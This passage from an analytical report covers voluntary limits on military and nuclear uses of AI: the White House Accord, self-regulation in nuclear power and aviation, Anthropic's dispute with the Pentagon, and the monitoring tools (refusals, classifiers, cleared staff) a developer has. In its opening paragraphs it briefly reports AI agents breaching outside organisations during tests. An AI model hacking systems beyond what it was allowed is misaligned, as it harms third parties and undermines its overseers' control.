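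Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The pause came about six months after the company dropped its general pledge to pause, which suggests that the written promise was not what mattered most.

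These decisions gave competitors an opening. While OpenAI held back its new model, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's choice to hold back is evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible.

Heavy outside pressure is part of the explanation. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. METR, an independent testing organisation, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in August, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Hawley's inquiry did not cause the first pause, which came earlier, but OpenAI's lawyers presumably expected trouble. A model that breaks into other people's computers is also a legal risk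 to its maker and a poor product.

The pauses are weak evidence that a voluntary nuclear limit would hold. When OpenAI stops running a dangerous agent, that agent stops being dangerous, whatever Google and Anthropic do. But a company that refuses to sell AI for drafting nuclear strike options achieves little if a rival sells it instead, and it would be refusing a customer who wants the product and may be able to punish the company.

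Some evidence suggests that restraint can spread. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Matching pledges like Altman's add to the benefit, but one company's refusal would not have undone it, since an evaluator inside Anthropic is useful even if Meta has none.

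### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leading companies made a joint promise to the government again. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
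- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that reads both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Trump called the tech companies' deal to "self-police" AI development "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* reports that it has no legal force or penalties. Each company can choose its own auditor, and there is no common method of testing. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted in the same article, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the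 risks.

The Accord acquired deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. CNA (2026) carried the White House's account of what they agreed:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
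| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The Accord's dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had none. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to find out whether the auditor is any good because the companies have not agreed to publish the reports. The Accord also repeats a mistake that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments by giving the same duties to firms in different businesses. Nvidia, for example, mainly sells chips, and its models are a sideline.

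Neither the reported terms nor the December milestones mention nuclear weapons or military customers. An auditor following them closely would look for models that hack or help someone make a nerve agent, but would have no reason to ask whether the Pentagon was using a model to rank strike options.

The Accord could still be a convenient place for a nuclear promise. Its signatories include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, the four companies whose Pentagon terms have drawn the most attention, so a joint clause would come close to ensuring that either all of them keep the limit or none does. Government approval might also ease the antitrust worry about competitors agreeing on what not to sell. Ee and O'Brien made a similar point about the 2023 commitments and the sharing of safety information. But the government would be sponsoring a promise that restricts it as a customer. The Trump administration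 demanded that each supplier separately allow its AI to be used for all lawful purposes, and it seems unlikely to invite them to jointly rule out one of those uses.

### Why self-regulation held in nuclear power and aviation

Defenders of voluntary limits can point to older industries that policed themselves with some success. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power, where they consider industry groups key to better safety. They conclude that voluntary schemes can also be important for frontier AI, and they make recommendations to both national regulators and the industry.

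The American nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each plant and scores it from one, the best, to four. It doesn't publish the scores, but other operators put pressure on plants that score badly, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together, considers the scores when setting premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the industry's self-regulation as unusually effective and links that to the combination of INPO, the insurer and federal regulators.

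The regulators mattered a good deal. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then criticised the management much more harshly to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. INPO's case was no stronger than before, but the owner was now losing money every day the reactors stood idle.

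Aviation has a comparable arrangement for reporting mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report errors in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. This gives pilots a reason to be honest, and the industry learns about thousands of small failures before they lead to crashes. The FAA can also ground an airline that ignores these failures.

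Commercial competition has also compromised safety in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX while Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee later blamed both the commercial pressure and the delegation. Boeing had strong long-term reasons to avoid a crash, but close competition with one rival outweighed them.

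The table compares the conditions that seem to have made self-regulation work with those a company limit on nuclear launch would face.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Airlines | A company limit on nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Slight: in 1979 most utilities had regional monopolies | Strong, but seldom over safety | Strong, for the same defence contracts |
| Harm to other firms from one firm's failure | Large: one accident turned the public against every plant | Large: passengers stay away | Uncertain: few outsiders might learn that a model was involved |
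| Inspection | INPO and federal inspectors enter the plants | Regulators inspect; pilots report | The company may not see how staff use its model |
| Punishment | The regulator can shut a plant; the insurer can raise premiums | The regulator can ground aircraft | The customer is part of the government that would have to punish it |
| Experience | Many minor faults to study | Thousands of reports a year | Very few crises, and most records are secret |

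Competition is probably the most important difference between utilities and AI companies. A utility in Pennsylvania didn't lose customers to one in Illinois by spending more on training, and it could often pass the cost on to households. An AI company that refuses nuclear work may lose the contract to a competitor within days.

Insurance is unlikely to restrain AI companies where voluntary commitments fail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers are better placed to judge rare disasters because assessing them is their job, while managers tend to treat a very small risk as no risk. An insurer can refuse cover or insist on safer practice, but this affects a company only if someone could claim damages from it after a disaster. A court could handle claims over a reactor leak, but a nuclear war might destroy the courts, the insurer and the company. Even after a smaller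 disaster, a supplier could argue that it had only followed the government's instructions.

The same paper also observes, more hopefully, that firms manage rare disasters better in older industries that have already had one. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, but the nuclear industry still set up INPO within a year. The Hugging Face attack, which also killed nobody, came about eleven weeks before the Accord. For military advice, the nearest equivalent is the reported plan to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Two months after CNN published that story, Anthropic extended its public rule on nuclear weapons to cover operating them, although no public evidence connects the two.

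## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was defending its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits did not mention nuclear weapons, but the dispute is the clearest evidence of how the government might treat a company that insisted on a nuclear limit the Pentagon did not want.

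### The contract and the new demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship developed, and the government did not dispute most of these facts. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

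Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon bought from Anthropic on those terms and recorded no supply chain risk in doing so until March 2026.

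In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers by ordering "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

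If Anthropic's Pentagon terms ever banned nuclear uses, its concession apparently included an offer to drop that ban. The company chose to defend its restrictions on the two uses for which it thought Claude least suitable. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had based its proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

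### Two accounts of a missile attack

The Pentagon's most damaging story about Anthropic concerns an exchange over missile defence between Amodei and Michael, who led the talks. Officials say Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon could call Anthropic during an attack. Anthropic calls this account "patently false" and says its draft contracts all allowed missile defence.

The two main press reports differ on the date of the exchange and the type of missile discussed. Albergotti, writing for Semafor, dated the exchange to early December 2025 and described hypersonic missiles. The Washington Post's account, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, described an intercontinental ballistic missile. It was published in late February and dated the meeting to "last month", which would be January, but treated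 it as the meeting Semafor had already reported. The Post's wording of Amodei's reply, "You could call us and we'd work it out", is an official's paraphrase.

Michael's court declaration supports the December date. It describes a negotiating meeting on 4 December at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call "in real time to seek authorization for a usage exception" to one of the red lines. The passage the court quotes does not mention a missile.

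Both sides may be partly right, since Anthropic may have offered a written exception for missile defence while Amodei suggested a phone call for unforeseen cases. The company's statement about its contract drafts does not show what Amodei said, and no recording is public. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, noted that Michael's claim about an "approval role" for the company was based on its offer to allow exceptions. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage terms.

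A phone call to the company would work very badly for a launch decision, because staff could spend most of the president's seven minutes looking for the right person there. The call would have been about permission, since Anthropic could not have switched the model off in the meantime. A company can avoid this problem by writing its exceptions into the contract, as Anthropic says it did.

The question was about shooting down a missile, although the Post's headline calls the scenario a nuclear attack. Neither side has described an argument over whether Claude could help launch a missile.

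### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

Hegseth said the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats contradict each other as judgements about Claude, because the first implies that the model is too risky to use and the second that the Pentagon needs it. They make more sense as bargaining, since either action would hurt Anthropic if it refused.

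Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

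Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. The dispute had started over two non-nuclear uses, but it now affected Anthropic's work with the agency. It is unclear whether the orders affected their joint classifier for nuclear questions.

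Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum from Michael. Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He wrote that the risk had grown in steps as Anthropic demanded terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role, turned hostile in the press and questioned the use of its technology in a military operation.

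On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of a hostile company that posed an unacceptable threat. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that a signed contract would have removed much of the threat, because Anthropic would have given up the terms that caused it. But this answer makes the designation look like a way to pressure Anthropic into signing, which is close to what Anthropic alleged.

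### What the rivals signed

The Pentagon had other suppliers. An official told Semafor on 24 February, three days before the deadline, that xAI had agreed to do classified work. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and Google confirmed one in April.

| Company | Date | Permitted use | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2025; the Pentagon cancelled its contracts after the March 2026 designation | Many military uses, including intelligence and cyber operations | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
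| xAI | By 24 February 2026 | All lawful purposes, including classified work | None made public |
| OpenAI | 27 February 2026, revised by 2 March | All lawful purposes on classified networks | Three red lines, with contract wording tied partly to existing law and policy |
| Google | Confirmed April 2026 | Any lawful government purpose on classified networks | Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance "should not" go ahead without human oversight; no veto for Google |

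OpenAI's public red lines include both of Anthropic's and a third on high-stakes decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated all three in July and says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. This raises the question of why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits but punished Anthropic for similar ones.

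One explanation for why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms but not Anthropic's is their legal form. OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions relies on existing rules, so the Pentagon gave up little by signing it. Anthropic wanted its limits to hold whatever the law permitted. In a memo to Anthropic staff, which The Information published in March, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He may have been biased, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

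Politics may also explain the dispute. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies AI in war, told the Post that it was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". Anthropic had opposed the administration on chip exports and state AI laws, and had hired former Biden officials. In his memo, Amodei also blamed the company's failure to support Trump. Both explanations could be true, and the public record does not show which mattered more. If politics mattered most, a company on better terms with the White House might get a nuclear limit that Anthropic could not.

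Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google sided with it in a brief they filed in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The docket also lists a brief supporting Anthropic from Rozenshtein, the law professor. He accepts that the government may buy its AI elsewhere, but the designation went much further.

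### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. One challenged the use of section 3252 of the defence code before Judge Lin in San Francisco, and the other challenged the use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In early rulings, Lin sided with Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon gets AI during the war with Iran. A nuclear crisis would give judges even more reason to defer to the Pentagon.

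On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin found no evidence of such an adversary. The government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it.

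The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that this was mainly about the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech and had denied it a chance to respond before imposing the penalties. The statute did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But Lin also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, so even her ruling would let it drop a supplier that insisted on a nuclear limit.

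The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, answered that Lin had underestimated the practical danger of a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that this leaves the Pentagon unsure what it can rely on. Like Michael's worry about a sudden refusal, this is a serious objection to vague terms but a weaker one to limits agreed in advance.

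The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court read the 2018 act as requiring only a reasonable judgement that a risk existed, not bad intentions on the supplier's part. The majority could therefore accept that Anthropic had acted without malice and still rule against it.

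The disagreement was partly about the word "manipulate" in the 2018 act, which covers the risk that someone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the word must imply malice, like the items before it, but the majority rejected this argument. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the act required the same malicious intent as section 3252.

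*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) criticizes the majority's evidence. The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply updates. In Lin's case, the undisputed evidence was that Anthropic cannot patch a deployed model, only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The majority could still reasonably worry that tests would miss a fault in a model that nobody fully understands.

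But that worry applies to every supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI's and Google's models are black boxes too, but Anthropic differed from both companies in refusing to sign.

On free speech, the D.C. Circuit majority ruled that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential, and that it may exclude a supplier for this. Lin had instead attributed the penalties to Anthropic's criticism. A company that quietly refused nuclear work would avoid that argument about motive, but under the majority's reasoning the Pentagon could still exclude it for refusing a term the department considered essential.

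### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief a week later. According to MeriTalk, they included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, both former national security advisers. Those three served in Democratic administrations, but the group also included officials from Republican ones. The officials pointed out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he signed the formal determination, and called this "conclusion first and justification later". They also warned that no company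 could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

The America First Policy Institute opposed a rehearing in November. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that the institute cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world. This puts safety-minded companies in an awkward position, because the warnings that justify their limits can also be used as evidence that their products are dangerous. Foretek also reports that the administration told the court on 18 November that the case raised no broad legal question worth settling.

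Requests for the full court to hear a case usually fail. But Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably take this one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also help Anthropic. News outlets had reported no decision by 4 December.

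### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size, since the July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue, according to the prospectus for its public share offering, which Reuters saw.

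Anthropic told the appeals court in March that the designation might lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic made that forecast while seeking an emergency order, and no figure for its actual losses is public. In its prospectus, the company says only that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions".

The designation matters more than the contract, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company earns 1 per cent of its revenue from government agencies and another 9 per cent from firms that also work for the military. Losing its government contracts would cost it 1 per cent of its revenue, while the total ban that Hegseth first announced could cost it 10 per cent. The penalty that the D.C. Circuit upheld falls in between, because contractors may have to stop using Claude in their government work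 but not necessarily elsewhere. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly.

Despite the dispute, investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when it went public on 19 November, and its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts that the shares fell back towards that price early the next day, when Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. His remarks may not have caused the fall, since newly listed shares often swing sharply.

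The government can also do more to an AI company than cancel its contract. According to the prospectus, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions in June on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions. No public evidence links the restrictions to the Pentagon dispute, but an AI company that expects to need export approval has a reason to avoid quarrelling with the government over nuclear planning.

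### How far the case applies to a nuclear limit

Anthropic kept its two limits through an ultimatum, a presidential order and months of litigation. This is good evidence that a company can keep a promise under government pressure. Its circumstances were relatively favourable, though, because it depended little on government revenue. The Post reported that Anthropic's employees supported the stance, which could help the company recruit.

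The limits did less to restrict the Pentagon. The department needed only one willing rival to Anthropic and found three. CNBC reported that the department also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Nobody outside the government knows whether Anthropic's refusal prevented any use of AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling, if it stands, makes a nuclear limit riskier for a company. The majority held it against Anthropic that Claude had refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A model trained to refuse nuclear strike planning would give the Pentagon a much stronger example to cite against a company. A limit on AI making the decision to strike should be safer, because no operation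 that follows current policy would violate it.

The Pentagon says its policy has not changed. During the dispute, a senior defence official told the Post that a human remains in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons" and that no policy under consideration would hand the decision to AI. But the Pentagon gave similar assurances about surveillance and autonomous weapons and still did not accept Anthropic's limits on them. Its agreement with OpenAI suggests it would accept a nuclear clause that repeated existing policy. It is untested whether it would accept one that still applied if the policy changed.

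Limits on nuclear decision support would probably meet more resistance. In his CNBC interview, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Neither is among the two uses that Anthropic refused in the negotiations, when it had agreed to drop most other restrictions. He may have been describing the company's public usage policy, which is much stricter. Either way, he wants suppliers to allow ordinary military work, which includes strike planning at Strategic Command. No company has yet pressed the Pentagon to limit how far AI influences the human who decides, which Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the Post is the real question.

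## How a limit could be checked and enforced inside classified systems

A company can enforce a nuclear limit only if it can find out that someone has broken it, and Anthropic mostly could not. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was a "purely contractual limit", according to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see the prompts that military staff typed. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

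When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, it claimed to have a better arrangement than other laboratories, which it criticised for relying mainly on usage policies. That was a fair description of Anthropic's position. OpenAI listed its own protections: a safety stack that it runs itself, cloud-only deployment, employees with security clearances, and the right to end the contract. It says these allow it to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. However, Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) described the technical systems as ones that OpenAI "plans to build", so some of these protections were still promises at the time.

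### Trained refusals

A company could train its model to refuse requests to draft a nuclear strike option or decide whether to launch. These refusals are part of the model, so they work even where the company has no connection to the system.

However, a model can base a refusal only on the text it receives. If a planner asks it to rank 40 sites by how long each would take to repair, the text may not show that the sites are missile silos or that the planner is considering nuclear weapons. A refusal rule broad enough to catch that request would also block much conventional planning.

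The customer may also ask for fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, citing records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the signed contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026), so the request does not establish what the Pentagon got.

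In his January memorandum, Hegseth similarly told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law, interprets this in *Military AI Policy by Contract* as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Tillipman adds that the agency in charge of civilian purchasing has proposed a clause to stop AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

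### Classifiers

Classifiers are easier to change than trained refusals, because a company can update them without retraining the model. They can block a request or flag it for a person to review. Their main difficulty is that nuclear requests are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose military staff send a model a million requests a day, of which 100 concern nuclear strike planning. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 10,100 alerts a day, only 95 of them real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce the total to about 1,100, which a small team could perhaps review.

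Flagging is safer than blocking in a crisis, and it also suits the problem of staff gradually starting to use a model for nuclear work. Claude Gov's risk scores show that the Pentagon will tolerate some recording. A company could ask that a cleared reviewer outside the unit using the model see such scores.

Nobody outside the agreement knows what happens if OpenAI's classifiers block a use that the law allows. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, and Tillipman asks which term would prevail. Sam Altman seemed to be relying more on bargaining power than on a contractual right when he said at a staff meeting that he hoped having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

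Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, written by anonymous contributors who consulted a national security lawyer, argues that OpenAI's red lines could hold only if its safeguards are allowed to block some lawful uses. It calls it strange that OpenAI had not published the term that guarantees this.

In its ruling, the D.C. Circuit counted against Anthropic even a theoretical ability to supply updates, which creates a further problem for any company that keeps technical control. OpenAI says it runs and updates classifiers on a live system. If it had a dispute with the Pentagon, the government could cite that ability as a supply chain risk.

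### Cloud deployment and cleared staff

Cloud-only deployment helps mainly by keeping the model on servers where OpenAI can run its classifiers. It is a weaker barrier to weapons use than OpenAI suggests. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI in the cloud can steer a weapon remotely, much as a human steers a drone.

Nuclear planners might also dislike depending on the cloud, because NC3 has to keep working after an attack cuts communications. If they came to rely on a model, they would have good reason to ask for a local copy. OpenAI would then have to refuse an important customer or give up most of its ability to see how their staff use the model.

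Cleared employees could notice things that a classifier misses, such as nuclear staff starting to use a tool built for conventional planning. But the lawyer consulted for Astral Codex Ten was very sceptical that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's employees a meaningful role in sensitive work. Even people with clearances see only what the Pentagon decides they need to know, and it guards few things more closely than nuclear war plans.

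An engineer who saw a breach could not lawfully describe it to colleagues who lack the right clearance, possibly including the executives who would have to decide what to do. Cleared staff are therefore likely to be most useful before a new tool is built, when they can ask what it is for.

### The right to end the contract

Tillipman objects that ending the agreement would come too late, because the forbidden use would already have happened. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Many military AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules and give each side only the dispute rights it negotiated. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which kind of agreement it had signed.

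The government might not let a supplier withdraw its model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

A company's right to terminate its contract could matter during the months or years in which the Pentagon builds a planning system, though it is useless in the minutes before a launch. If the company learned early enough from an exercise that staff were testing its model on nuclear options, a threat to end the contract might persuade them to use something else.

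### Whether a contract can fix today's law

OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions depends on existing rules, so it matters whether those are the rules of February 2026 or the ones in force when someone uses the model. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company meant the law "applicable at the time the contract is signed".

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published words of OpenAI's contract do not freeze the law. Phrases such as "all lawful purposes" normally refer to the law at the time of performance. Parties who want to fix the law at an earlier date write a freezing clause, which is found mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI has published no such clause. The contract does cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence describes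 the directive's testing requirements, and Howard and Versweyveld see no promise in it to keep following the 2023 version.

They also rely on Supreme Court precedents. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had given an injured couple free passes for life in 1871. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the court refused to enforce the deal. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings institutions that took over failing ones. Congress then abolished those rules, and the new law applied despite the promise.

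The argument from the wording is stronger than the one from precedent. These cases show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law, but a nuclear limit does not require that. In *Mottley*, the new law prohibited what the contract promised. A new policy that let AI make launch decisions would only permit them, and the Pentagon could still be bound by its own promise not to use a particular product that way. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) treats negotiated restrictions of this kind as "basic procurement law". *Winstar* even gives the companies some support, because the government lost and was liable for breaking its promise. (Damages would be little comfort after a nuclear launch.)

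A company can avoid most of this trouble by spelling out the forbidden use in the contract itself, without referring to any policy, as the narrow clause sketched earlier does.

The question already matters for the White House framework's nuclear ban, which Trump rescinded in June 2026, after OpenAI had signed. On Mulligan's reading, the ban still counts under the contract if a White House framework qualifies as law, regulation or Pentagon policy. Howard and Versweyveld's reading implies that the ban stopped counting in June, so the clause now depends mainly on section 1638's statement of policy and whatever the Pentagon's rules require. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Howard and Versweyveld that the Pentagon can change its own policies "whenever it wants".

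A company might not notice such a change, and if a nuclear rule were classified, the company might never learn that it had changed. The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the public learned of it from Bloomberg's June report, carried by NDTV.

Even if a policy's wording stayed the same, people could still interpret it differently. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government calls "appropriate", the key word in Directive 3000.09, "a flexible term". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) identifies a similar problem with "autonomous weapons", a term nobody can agree on how to define.

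### How a model's work could reach a nuclear planner

American defence and intelligence agencies first used Claude through another company, Palantir, in November 2024, according to the March ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Arrangements like this put at least one more company between the developer and the user. The table traces a hypothetical model whose licence forbids drafting nuclear strike options. The last column assumes the developer has no more access than Anthropic had.

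| Step | What happens | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer licenses its model to a defence contractor | The contract and the stated purpose |
| 2 | The contractor builds the model into a tool that finds mobile missile launchers and ranks them as targets | Whatever the contractor chooses to share |
| 3 | The Pentagon tests the tool and installs it on a classified network | The Pentagon's feedback, but no prompts or answers |
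| 4 | An analyst copies the tool's top 20 sites into an intelligence report | Nothing |
| 5 | A nuclear planner uses the report to draft a strike option | Nothing |

From step 3 on, the developer cannot see how its model is used. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it could influence its models only before the Pentagon put them into operation. A company with OpenAI's arrangement might still see the analyst's request at step 4, but it too would miss step 5, because the planner reads a document without using the model.

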